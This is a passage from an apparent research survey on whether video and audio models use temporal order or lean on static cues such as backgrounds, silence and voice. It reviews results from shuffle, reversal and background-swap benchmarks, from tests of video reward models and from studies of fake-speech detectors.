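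Most pairs consist of separate recordings made for the benchmark, so a model could get the answer from a small difference in a single frame. GPT-5 scored near chance when given one frame, which suggests that this rarely happened.

Success on such pairs is good evidence that a model uses time, but failure is harder to interpret because the sampled frames may have missed the relevant movement. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 48.2% to 56.2% when the sampling rate increased from one to five frames per second, but fell to 49.7% at ten. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were weakest on properties such as speed and force, which are hard to judge from one frame per second.

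Comparing two models on the same questions can also help explain why shuffling the frames lowers a model's score only slightly. *ORDO* (2026) uses TOMATO, a motion benchmark, to test models trained with examples whose answers depend on order. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the original models' scores by about 9 points and the trained models' scores by 24 to 30, which left the trained models within 2.3 points of the originals under the same perturbation. Order must therefore help in answering the questions, and the trained models could not recover much of it from the shuffled frames. The original models lost less because they made less use of order, not because order was unimportant.

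With shuffled frames, the trained models fell back to about the level of the original models, not far below it, as expected if shuffling mostly removed the benefit of the training. Unnatural input could still explain some of their larger drop, if the training made them more sensitive to any disruption. Keeping neighbouring frames together in pairs recovered only about 1.5 points, so most of the useful order spanned more than two frames.

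### Reversed clips and familiar sequences

Models can also get the order wrong by relying on the order in which events usually happen. Ahn and colleagues had three models put a list of events from instructional videos in order, then rearranged the events in the videos and tested the models again. GPT-4o put 40.8% of the original sequences from one dataset in the right order, but only 2.1% of the rearranged ones. In 80% of the cases it got right before the rearrangement and wrong after, it gave the same answer both times. One rearranged campfire video showed the ashes before the fire, but GPT-4o still listed lighting the fire first.

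Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much the same. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but their errors are still informative. The models used the frames to identify which steps were present, and knowledge of how people usually build a campfire to put them in order. This form of static reliance looks like temporal understanding as long as the video follows the usual sequence.

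GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better when the events had no usual order. Ahn and colleagues joined unrelated clips, so someone might dive and then eat spaghetti. With four clips, GPT-4o got the full order right 80% of the time, close to the 85% people scored. With eight, it fell to 52%, while people scored 80%. LLaVA-OneVision identified 81% of the events with four clips but got the full order right only 23% of the time. The tasks differ in other ways, but GPT-4o's trouble with rearranged instructions can't have come simply from an inability to register order.

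*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with cooking videos and newer models. When the steps were rearranged, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69.1% of the time, GPT-5-nano 24.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 16.0%, compared with 94.9% for people. Across these videos, blank videos and videos unrelated to the question, 56% to 70% of the models' wrong answers were the ones the usual cooking sequence would suggest.

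Another of their tests had the models describe clips with inserted anomalies. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as an added object or a colour shift, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames or a few missing seconds. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, increasing the model size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised spatial detection from 19.3% to 56.2% but left temporal detection at about 3%. A language model judged the free-form answers, so small differences may not mean much, but the gaps between spatial and temporal detection are large.

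Sethuraman and colleagues also tested abilities that require several frames but not a familiar sequence. In one test, the camera panned, tilted or zoomed over a still scene, and models chose the motion from six options. No model was correct more than 24.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for chance and 98% for people.

In another test, the researchers split each frame into several mostly black frames, each showing different strips of the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about time fell from 74% to 8%, while people kept 97% of their correct answers. Models with a fixed frame limit may have received too few of the masked frames. But when the researchers put the same frames side by side in one image, every model regained most of its lost accuracy, so much of the difficulty lay in combining information over time.

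Reversal also has problems as a test, because people expect time to run forwards too. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) draws on an experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips in both directions. They misjudged 39% of the reversed clips but only 9% of the forward ones. They did worst on back-and-forth motion, such as a swing, which looks much the same in both directions. A model that labels a reversed clip of this kind as forward makes the same mistake people do, so a fair test needs clips whose direction is visible.

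*Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that includes 613 hand-picked videos for judging whether playback is forward or backward. It also includes videos with one human-written caption for each direction, so a model has to choose between, say, a door opening and a door closing.

A reversed clip might also be too unnatural for a model to process at all, a possibility that *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) tested. A model receives order from both the sequence of the frames and the position codes attached to them. Accuracy fell when the researchers reversed only one of these. When the two agreed, models generally followed reversed videos well, so reversal alone did not explain the drops.

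Reversed clips were still harder. In six of seven models, wrong answers described the forward version of the event about twice as often as random errors would. For example, when footage of a building going up was reversed to look like a demolition, models described it as construction. Confusion from unnatural input would not by itself favour the forward answer.

Video networks differ in how sensitive they are to the direction of time. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares the representations that several encoders produce for a clip and its reversal. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the representations point in the same direction, was 0.85 for VideoPrism and 0.37 for V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of a video's representation. V-JEPA 2 was also more sensitive on a measure based on opposite verbs, such as open and close, with a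 flip rate of 0.77 compared with 0.43 for VideoPrism. A language model that receives video through an encoder that hardly registers direction gets little information about the order in which events happened.

### Models that judge generated video

Weak sensitivity to order becomes a practical problem when developers use one model to train another. Video reward models score generated clips, and developers train video generators to earn higher scores. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can tell an ordinary generated clip from a shuffled copy. They cut 1,000 high-motion clips into six segments each and rearranged the segments so that none stayed in place.

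People preferred the original in all the pairs they judged. The best of nine reward models, VideoReward, preferred it 60.8% of the time, and six of the nine scored at or below chance (50%). GPT-4.1, a general model prompted as a judge, reached 58.9%.

Some of the lowest scores come from the benchmark counting ties as wrong. LiFT scored 11.9%, but it gave both clips the same score in 61% of pairs across the whole benchmark. On the shuffled pairs where its scores differed, it rated the original higher 43% of the time. Excluding ties also raises VideoScore v1 from 49.5% to 55.6%. Even so, no model comes close to human accuracy.

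PickScore scores each frame independently, so it can't detect order. It chose the original over the shuffled version in 45% of pairs, yet it was the most accurate model, at 89.6%, at telling a strong generator's clips from a weaker one's. A model can therefore score high on ordinary comparisons from the look of individual frames alone. Rankings on five published benchmarks, two of them meant to test temporal understanding, did not predict which models would detect shuffling.

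Too few frames may explain part of the failure. VideoReward scored 66.1% with more frames, 16.9 points higher than with four. But GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 6.6 and 6.1 points lower with more frames. Training on such pairs helped far more, raising accuracy on new prompts to between 84.9% and 89.5%.

This test is easier in one respect than a question about events, because a shuffled clip contains sudden jumps and a viewer can reject it without knowing what should have happened first. The models' errors therefore show that they often miss broken motion. A model that learned to spot the jumps could pass without understanding the sequence.

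### Sound and words

There is less evidence on time order for sound than for video. In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, Primus and Widmer (2026) used a close equivalent of the paired clips. They made pairs of 10-second recordings with the same background and the same two sounds in opposite order, then asked three open models whether one sound came before or after the other. When they replaced a model's early representation of one recording with that of the other recording in the pair, its answer shifted strongly towards the answer for that other recording. The models' judgments therefore depended on the order of the sounds, not just on which sounds were present.

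The models were much worse at exact timing. When asked when a sound began in 15- to 30-second natural recordings, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni were off by about two seconds on average. AF-Next was off by 6.5 seconds and answered zero in 56% of cases. An error of two seconds would completely hide a speaker's hesitation. Primus and Widmer used isolated sounds such as footsteps, so their results don't show whether these models use the order of sounds in prosody or music.

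In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) scrambled the words in 273 questions that came with pictures or video and sound. At the highest level of scrambling, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 84.2% to 75.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an older and smaller model, fell from 68.4% to 53.8%. Deleting words lowered Gemini's score more than scrambling them did (11.6 points against 8.6), while scrambling had the larger effect on the Qwen model.

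These drops are larger than most of the drops for shuffled video, but they don't show that the models track the order of events in a text. In Kang and colleagues' example, the text is the question and its answer options, so scrambling it can make the task hard to understand even when the answer depends on a single object in the picture. A cleaner test would leave the question intact and change only the order of opinions in a review, for example from "I hated it and then I loved it" to "I loved it and then I hated it."

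## Swapping backgrounds and people in video

A model that answers correctly from shuffled frames could be using the scenery, the person's pose or an object in the person's hands. Replacing the background while keeping the person tests the scenery separately. In most of these tests, models' answers matched the new background more often than the person. It is hard to say how much of this is a fault, because the background is often good evidence and the edited clips are strange in other ways too.

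### Scenes without people

Covering the people in a clip shows how well a network can recognise an action from its surroundings. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, tracked the people in the Kinetics-400 videos and painted grey boxes over them. A network trained on ordinary videos recognised the action in 74.5% of ordinary clips and 38.7% of covered ones. A second network, trained only on covered clips, recognised the action in 65.7% of ordinary clips.

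The second network must have seen some people in training, though Weinzaepfel and Rogez describe it as never having seen a human. Their person detector often failed on close-ups of faces and on first-person video. The grey boxes also show where people go, but they hide most of how people move. Training on the covered clips improved accuracy on some actions, such as long jump, where it rose from 62% to 72%.

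Chung and colleagues used their toolkit, HAT, to remove people more precisely, and tested 74 networks trained on Kinetics-400. The networks kept about 70% of their accuracy when only the background remained, and about 30% when only the person remained.

### People in the wrong place

For HAT's swapped clips, Chung and colleagues took the new background from the same action class, from a random class, from one of the five classes with the most similar scenery, or from one of the 200 classes with the least similar scenery. They measured similarity with a network trained to recognise places.

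With random backgrounds, an average of 16.8% of the networks' answers matched the person and 29.5% matched the background. More than half matched neither, so the swap often confused the networks without pulling them towards the background's action. These are the results for SlowFast, one of the more accurate networks, in its ResNet-101 version:

| Source of the new background | Follows the person | Follows the background |
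|---|---|---|
| Same class | 69.6% | (same answer) |
| Class with similar scenery | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Random class | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| Class with very different scenery | 15.4% | 40.0% |

This network recognised 78.1% of the original clips. Pasting a person into a new scene of the right kind therefore lowered its accuracy by about 8 points, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same clips. Using a random kind of scene lowered it by another 51 points. Similar scenery probably does less harm because it also fits the person's action.

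Chung and colleagues conclude that training with fewer frames increases reliance on the background, but the effect they report is small. One type of network kept 67.9% of its accuracy on background-only clips when trained with eight frames and 69.4% when trained with three. They also compared published networks whose other settings did not always match.

Pretraining on more video had a larger effect, but only on how often the network classified swapped clips by the person in them. A network called CSN did so for 19.5% of clips without pretraining and 25.3% after pretraining on a very large collection of social-media videos. The share it classified by the background changed little, from 30.8% to 32.1%.

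### Larger models and more frames

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared larger and smaller vision-language models. They tested InternVL3 (an open model family from 2025), Slow-Only (a conventional video network), and CLIP and SigLIP2 (which match single images to text) on the same five-option questions about HAT's swapped clips. Three of the five options were random.

| Model | Follows the person | Follows the background | Neither |
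|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 (one frame) | 25.5% | 58.9% | 15.6% |
| CLIP (one frame) | 29.3% | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3% | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7% | 48.4% | 5.9% |

Increasing the model's size from 8 to 78 billion parameters raised the share of answers that matched the person's action by 5.4 points, but lowered the share that matched the background by only 0.4. Nearly all of the gain came from answers that had matched neither, so the larger model was better at recognising one of the two actions in the clip but relied on the background almost as often.

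Giving InternVL3 more frames improved both measures. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to information about movement. That is plausible, but more frames also increase the chance that one shows a revealing pose. Testing the same frames in shuffled order would help separate these explanations.

The averages hide very large differences between backgrounds. When CLIP had to choose from all 400 Kinetics labels, it followed some backgrounds in most clips and others in none:

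| Background class | Follows the background | Follows the person |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting a weather forecast | 89.1% | 3.6% |
| Decorating a Christmas tree | 75.4% | 4.6% |
| Cutting pineapple | 70.4% | 0% |
| Ice skating | 69.4% | 0% |
| Cleaning a toilet | 68.1% | 0% |
| Dancing ballet | 0% | 10.9% |
| Playing the clarinet | 0% | 10.9% |
| Washing feet | 0% | 10.9% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute high bias to backgrounds that are distinctive and consistently appear with one action. This fits the ice rink and the weather map, but the pineapple is less clearly scenery. HAT leaves handled objects in the background, so the pineapple can stay in the clip after the person cutting it is removed. "Background" in these results therefore includes objects central to the action.

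Instructions can shift a model's answers somewhat from the background toward the person. With a neutral question, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed the person in 39.1% of clips and the background in 51.4%. When Zhou and colleagues told it to ignore the background, it followed the person in 40.9% and the background in 47.0%. They then had another model write 20 prompts, revising them based on the scores. With the best prompt, GPT-4o mini followed the person in 46.7% of clips and the background in 41.6%. But with another prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the figures were 39.2% and 48.4%, so the gain depended heavily on the exact wording.

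### Whether the editing causes the errors

A pasted person has cut edges and may be missing the object that explains the movement. The background has a filled-in patch but is mostly intact. If the editing damages evidence about the person more than evidence about the scene, a network could rely on the background only because it is clearer.

HAT's same-class control doesn't rule this out, because the background in those clips is also a clue to the right answer. A network can therefore score well even if it can't get any information from the pasted person.

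People can help check whether the action is still visible after a swap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, built a set of swapped clips called SCUBA, for static cues in the background. They used masks to cut people out of videos and pasted them onto still images (photographs of places, AI-generated scenes or wavy stripes). Three online workers then judged whether the moving part of each sampled clip showed the labelled action. The majority said yes for 96% of the clips from the UCF101 dataset, 86% from HMDB51 and 85% from Kinetics-400.

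Networks did much worse. Swin-T, a video transformer, fell from 96.2% on the original UCF101 clips to 42.3% on the SCUBA versions, and from 74.0% to 41.7% on Kinetics-400. The workers had an easier task because they only confirmed a label, while the network had to pick one from 101 or 400. But their answers still show that most of the clips contain enough evidence to recognise the action.

Li and colleagues also checked that the swap had removed the old scene. A classifier that used only scene features lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the new clips. In *Learning to Generalize without Bias for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a similar drop on SCUBA for video models built on CLIP, including some that did well on the ordinary UCF101 videos.

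Mimed actions avoid the editing problem because the clips are real. For the Mimetics dataset, Weinzaepfel and Rogez searched YouTube for people miming actions from 50 Kinetics classes and kept 713 clips in which a human observer could recognise the action. One clip shows footballers celebrating a goal by pretending to bowl. A network that recognised 74.5% of ordinary Kinetics clips got 8.6% of the Mimetics clips right, averaged over classes. On the 584 clips with no clue from an object or the scene, it got 4.5%.

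These clips differ from ordinary video in more than their missing context. Mime artists exaggerate, and the network did worse on their clips (4.9%) than on other people's (9.8%). Many of the 400 labels are also hard to tell apart without objects, such as those for eating different foods. Another network in the same study improved from 14.2% to 25.1% when trained on only the 50 relevant classes. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, InternVL3-78B got 66.6% right with five options per clip, whereas the original figures suggest near-total failure.

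Chung and colleagues found that networks that predicted the person's action more often in HAT's random swaps also tended to do better on Mimetics. This supports using the pasted clips as a measure, although the correlation may arise partly because networks that are better overall do better on both.

Computer graphics allow a cleaner swap. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, recorded two actors with motion capture, applied the movements to animated characters and placed the same animation on different backgrounds. There is no old background to remove and no hole to fill. Each question had four options:

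| | Blank background | Matching background | Mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 68.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, after three examples | 74.4% | 94.2% | 52.3% |

Cho and colleagues note that the animations aren't realistic, which may lower the models' scores overall. But the animation is the same in all three columns, so it can't easily explain the differences between them. GPT-4o mini scored much higher when given three examples (last row), which suggests that its low scores came partly from the task being unfamiliar. But the gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds also grew, from 29 points to 42. Both models are from 2024, so their overall scores are out of date.

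### Static cues that survive the swap

A model can follow the person without using movement, since a single frame can show clothing, body shape and a revealing pose. CLIP received only the middle frame of each clip, so it couldn't use movement, yet it followed the person in 29.3% of the five-choice questions. It chose each of the three unrelated options about 6% of the time, so 29.3% was well above guessing.

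Li and colleagues tested static cues in the foreground with a second set of clips, SCUFO. Each one repeats a single frame from a SCUBA clip for its whole length, so the person remains but the motion and the original background are gone. Swin-T recognised 18.2% of the SCUFO clips made from Kinetics-400, compared with 41.7% of the moving SCUBA versions.

They also counted how often a network was right on a moving clip but wrong on its frozen copy. By this count, Swin-T was also right on the frozen copies of about 38% of the moving Kinetics clips it got right, compared with 13% for UCF101.

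Li and colleagues treat high accuracy on frozen clips as a sign of static bias, which seems too broad. A bicycle helmet is a poor reason to answer "cycling", since people also wear helmets while standing around. A still picture of a golfer mid-swing is much better evidence of golf. SCUFO can't distinguish the helmet from the pose. A low score is also ambiguous, because it may only reflect the clips' unnatural stillness, as in the C3D tests.

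Li and colleagues created a direct conflict by pasting a motionless person from another clip into SCUBA clips with striped backgrounds. On HMDB51, this lowered Swin-T's accuracy by about 5 points. Some of that loss may have occurred because the added person covered part of the original one.

A more precise test changes one feature of the person and keeps the movement the same. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) rendered the same motions with seven skin textures, keeping the clothing, camera and background fixed. One network labelled a movement "cartwheeling" when the figure had lighter skin and "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure had darker skin.

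All three networks in the main test changed some answers when only the skin tone differed. TC-CLIP, the most accurate on the rendered clips, changed its answers most often. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Băltărețu and colleagues found almost no pairs of skin tones with significantly more changes than the rest. Their results show sensitivity to appearance but not a consistent bias against a particular group. Testing an equally large but irrelevant change, such as a different shirt colour, would show whether skin tone matters more than other visual details.

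Băltărețu and colleagues chose rendering over AI-generated video because they doubted that a generator could change one attribute without changing others. *CounterVid* (2026) does use image and video generation, but it makes the opposite swap, keeping the scene and changing the action. Given a frame from a real clip, a multimodal language model proposes other actions that the visible people and objects could plausibly perform. A second prompt discards proposals that need absent objects or are too similar to another proposal. This produces difficult contrasts for video-language models, in which the opening scene doesn't reveal the action. However, a generator can still alter a face or the lighting along with the movement.

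### When the background is good evidence

To test how a network performs when it can't use the background, Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on cut-out people from 50 Kinetics classes. Its accuracy on ordinary clips was 23.5%, compared with 49.9% for the same network trained on full frames.

The 26-point loss overstates the value of scenery because the cut-outs also remove objects and other people. Most of the 50 classes, which are the ones in Mimetics, involve handling objects. In each clip, the cut-outs keep only the person the detector was most confident about. But scenery clearly helps with some actions. Zhou and colleagues point out that swimming is hard to identify without the water.

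Using the background can be right on average even when it produces errors on swapped clips. Let $m$ be the movement and $b$ the background. If the two are independent once the action is known, and actions A and B are equally common, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid m, b)}{P(B \mid m, b)} = \frac{P(m \mid A)}{P(m \mid B)} \times \frac{P(b \mid A)}{P(b \mid B)}.$$

Suppose the movement a network detects makes playing the violin five times as likely as ice skating, but the rink makes skating fifty times as likely as playing the violin. Together, they make skating ten times as likely. Answering "skating" would be right for ten out of eleven ordinary clips with this evidence, but wrong for every clip in which someone has pasted a violinist onto a rink.

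A network can therefore fail a swap test because it gives the background too much weight or because it recognises movement poorly. The cut-out network offers some evidence of the second problem. It never received either background, so its accuracy was almost the same on swapped clips as on ordinary ones, but it still recognised only 23.3% of people in the swapped clips.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce background reliance without discarding the background. One network received both the full frames and the outline of the person, and learned how much weight to give each region. In another experiment, they added clips of people pasted onto unrelated scenes to the training data.

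| Slow-Only version | Ordinary clips | Follows the person | Follows the background | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full frames | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
| Cut-out person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Full frames with learned weighting | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Full frames plus swapped training clips | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 10.2% |

The learned weighting slightly improved every measure. Training on swapped clips reduced background reliance more but lowered scores on ordinary clips by about 3 points. It may have helped on the swapped test partly because the model had already seen pasted people in training. That familiarity can't explain the improvement on Mimetics, which contains no pasted clips.

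The drop on ordinary clips would matter less if real life offered more varied combinations of actions and scenes than the datasets do. Bae and colleagues argue that it does, and that datasets contain few combinations because varied ones are expensive to collect. They also warn that removing scene information altogether discards useful context, so they train one model to represent the action and the scene separately. A user can then choose how much to rely on each.

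People often stand next to a piano without playing it. In *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) collected real clips like this, in which the usual setting and objects are present but the action never happens. Each question had 11 options, including the absent action and "None". The best model tested, VideoLLaMA3-7B, correctly chose "None" for 51.5% of the clips, and most models scored between 20% and 35%. When the action did take place, most models recognised it more than 90% of the time.

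A tendency to avoid answering "None" would explain only part of the failure. Ovis2.5-9B correctly chose "None" for 34.1% of these clips, but it did so for 78.7% of ordinary UCF101 clips when Abdullah and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None". Accuracy on the new clips also rose when they removed the option naming the action that the setting suggests, often nearly to the level for actions that really happen.

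In a separate test, 36 people judged whether the action was absent and were right 86.6% of the time, though they answered a simpler question than the models did. Model size helped more here than in the swap test. Qwen2.5-VL scored 25.1% with 7 billion parameters and 45.7% with 72 billion.

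## Swapping voices, sounds and soundtracks

Swapping the background of a video requires cutting out a person and filling the hole. Sound is easier to edit because a microphone records the sum of the sounds that reach it. A researcher can put a new background behind a dog's bark by adding two recordings, without altering the bark. Changing a speaker's voice is harder because timbre and prosody come from the same vibration.

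### New backgrounds behind the same sound

In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed sounds from five public collections with unrelated backgrounds set 8 decibels quieter than the target sound. They kept 16,378 clips after annotators discarded mixtures in which one sound drowned out or resembled the other. The network gets one or five labelled examples of each new class, such as coughing, and then classifies further clips. In matched tests, each class keeps the backgrounds it had in the examples, while in mismatched tests its new clips can have backgrounds that go with other classes.

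These are some of the results with five examples per class:

| Encoder | Classifier | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Nearest class average | 71.9% | 61.2% |
| CLAP | Nearest class average | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Nearest class average | 94.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Cosine similarity | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Proto-LP | 98.2% | 96.7% |

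Large pretrained encoders made far fewer errors overall but lost nearly as many points as the small network. When Abu Ayoub and colleagues removed the background from the new clips, accuracy was between the matched and mismatched results. This suggests that a familiar background helps and a misleading one hurts, although a clip without background also differs from the noisy examples.

More examples made the problem worse. The small network lost 2.3 points in the mismatched test with one example per class and 10.8 points with five.

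To explain the losses, Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that a background mostly changes the length of a representation, not its direction, so classifiers that ignore length should be less affected. Their table doesn't support this for large encoders. Cosine similarity ignores length, yet it lost 10.4 points with Qwen2-Audio, slightly more than the nearest-average classifier. Proto-LP did much better, probably because it processes all the unlabelled test clips together and can group similar ones. A device that must classify recordings one at a time couldn't do this.

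Some of the backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner, are static, but others, such as thunder and church bells, change over time. The test therefore measures reliance on context in general, not just on static context.

### Sounds that occur together

Mixing makes it easy to control the background, but real recordings show which contexts accompany a sound outside the laboratory. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used recordings from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips. They selected clips in which a target sound came with a second one. In one training set, for example, every applause clip also contained laughter, and no clip from the other classes did. They then tested the classifier on applause with and without laughter.

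Each score below is the average of the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips correctly rejected, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 0.5. The last two columns give the scores of a classifier trained without the second sound, to show whether one set of clips was easier to begin with.

| Target and second sound | Trained with it, tested with it | Trained with it, tested without | Trained without it, tested with it | Trained without it, tested without |
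|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Bolaños and colleagues attribute the drop between the first two columns to the missing sound, but those columns compare different recordings, which may not be equally difficult. In the last two columns, the classifier trained without wind also scored 0.08 lower on windless bird clips, so the difference in recordings could account for almost half of the 0.18 drop. For applause, the clips without laughter were easier, so the drop of 0.08 probably understates the reliance on laughter.

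The liquid result is the clearest. Both tests use the same clips of other sounds, so the whole drop of 0.27 comes from the liquid clips. Since these make up half the score, the share the classifier recognised fell by about 54 percentage points.

A perfect correlation with the clock had no such effect on the dog classifier. Perhaps barking is so easy to recognise that the clock helped little, which would fit the idea of availability. Small effects could also go unnoticed with 50 test clips per class.

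### Silence in fake-speech detection

Detectors of synthetic speech learned to use silence as a shortcut. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for this task, genuine recordings have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones do. Müller and colleagues showed that the length of the silence alone separates the two classes well above chance, as Elabid and Arar (2026) recount in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*. This silence reflects how someone prepared the recording and carries little information about the voice, though it isn't strictly a static factor because it doesn't last through the clip.

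Elabid and Arar trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech encoder, to tell genuine clips from fakes. When they trimmed the silence from the ends of the test recordings but kept the pauses within the speech, the equal error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine clips as often as it accepts fakes.

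Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, did the opposite, adding four seconds of silence or noise. For one detector, adding silence to the start of fake clips raised a weighted error score by 64 times its original value, and adding it to genuine clips as well raised the score by 63 times. The nearly identical results make sense if the detector treats silence as a sign that a clip is genuine, because the added silence would then help fakes pass without causing real recordings to be rejected.

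The 64-fold increase looks large because the first detector's cost started at only 0.004. It rose to about 0.26 after the edit. A second detector, trained with random trimming of non-speech among other changes to the audio, went from 0.203 to about 0.30 under the same edit. The first detector was therefore far more sensitive to silence, but even with its shortcut broken it did about as well as the second. Trimming may not fully explain the second detector's stability, since its training also added echoes, noise and phone-line effects.

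To tell a shortcut from ordinary difficulty, Rubio and colleagues compared two detectors with different training. Phone-line compression degraded both by similar proportions, which suggests that it made the task harder in general, but added silence hurt one far more than the other. They also found that training on a second dataset didn't remove the shortcut, because that dataset's training recordings had the same imbalance.

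Some silence is legitimate evidence. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) traces 7% to 25% of one detector's evidence to pauses and other non-speech, and notes that speech generators struggle to reproduce natural pauses. Deleting every pause would remove this evidence along with the shortcut, so trimming silence only from the start and end of a recording is a better test.

### When the words and the voice disagree

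Large audio models more often make too little use of the voice. *DEAF* (2026) contains 2,756 clips, and in most of them the words conflict with something else in the recording. A sentence about good news might be spoken in a sad tone, someone might describe a quiet kitchen while traffic is audible in the background, or a young man's voice might say "as a retired grandmother". The questions are about the sound, such as what emotion the voice conveys. In some tests, a written prompt also describes the sound incorrectly.

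*DEAF* tested seven models and concluded that text mostly determines their answers, but its main score is a poor way to show this. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on conflicting clips and the rate at which the judge's verdict (correct, misled by the text, or otherwise wrong) differs between a conflicting clip and its matched version. A perfect model would be correct on both versions, so its verdicts would never differ and it would score zero.

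If a model gets every matched clip right and a share $p$ of the conflicting ones, the published formula gives

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{p + (1-p)} = 2p(1-p),$$

which can't exceed 50%. All the scores in the paper's results are in fact below 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47.1% on speaker identity without a misleading prompt, which by this formula could mean an accuracy of either 38% or 62%. The scores therefore can't rank the models, and the case for text dominance has to rest on the answers themselves.

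*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) provides better evidence. It keeps the speaker and the words but makes the voice sound frustrated, which is the opposite of a static swap, $(s, d')$ instead of $(s', d)$. A speaker-recognition model rated clips within an item as similar to each other as different recordings of the same speaker are, so the edit seems to have preserved the speaker's identity. Listeners could hear the difference in 15-second excerpts. All eight models answered between 48% and 50% correctly, and none labelled more than 4% of either version frustrated. A dedicated emotion recogniser also labelled 82% of the frustrated clips neutral, so the frustration was fairly subtle.

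Conflicts between words and voice also occur naturally. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, estimated how far apart the words and voice were in emotional tone, using three collections of speech that included MOSEI. Audio models made more errors when the two were further apart. Conventional classifiers trained on the same measurements made fewer, perhaps because they had learned what particular mismatches mean. The comparison is rough because those classifiers used only a handful of summary numbers, but it suggests that findings about general audio models may not hold for networks trained specifically on sentiment.

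None of this is evidence that models rely on timbre. A model that scores a spoken review from its words alone, such as "it was fine", will miss the reviewer's hesitation, but its score also won't depend on whose voice it is.

### Changing only the speaker

The most direct test of whether a model relies on timbre would be to convert a recording to another speaker's voice, keep the words and prosody, and check whether the predicted emotion changes. No one appears to have published such a test for emotion recognition. This is a large gap, since timbre is one of the main examples of the static cues said to dominate sentiment analysis.

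The closest work uses voice conversion for other purposes. *CO-VADA* (2025) converts emotional speech into the voices of other speakers and adds the converted clips to the training data, so that a classifier learns not to associate particular voices with particular emotions. It doesn't use the clips to measure how much an existing classifier relied on the voice. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) uses conversion to test fake-speech detectors, checking whether a new voice shifts a detector's output more on recordings that a separate measure has flagged as sensitive to the speaker.

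One obstacle is that voice conversion can damage the emotion in a recording. Yao, Liu and colleagues note in *EASY* (2025) that most systems for disguising a speaker separate speech into words and identity and often neglect emotion. The numbers that represent the speaker can also carry emotion, according to *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?* (2025). Replacing them to change the speaker might therefore also make a sad recording sound more cheerful. Ordinary conversion also keeps the original accent (*Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, 2026), so part of the speaker's identity would remain after the swap.

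Privacy researchers have already built much of what the test needs. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that hide a speaker's identity and try to preserve the words and emotional state, and it measures all three automatically. A fall in the emotion score counts against the conversion system, but the score would also fall if the conversion were perfect and the emotion recogniser had relied on the original timbre. Human listeners could separate these explanations. If people still hear sadness in the converted clip but the recogniser no longer detects it, the recogniser is more likely to be at fault.

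### What a soundtrack edit changes

Replacing a video's entire soundtrack is much easier than converting a voice, and many more studies have done it. The edit answers a different question, because it changes everything the sound channel carries:

| Edit | Static factor in the sound | Dynamic factor in the sound | Timing against the picture |
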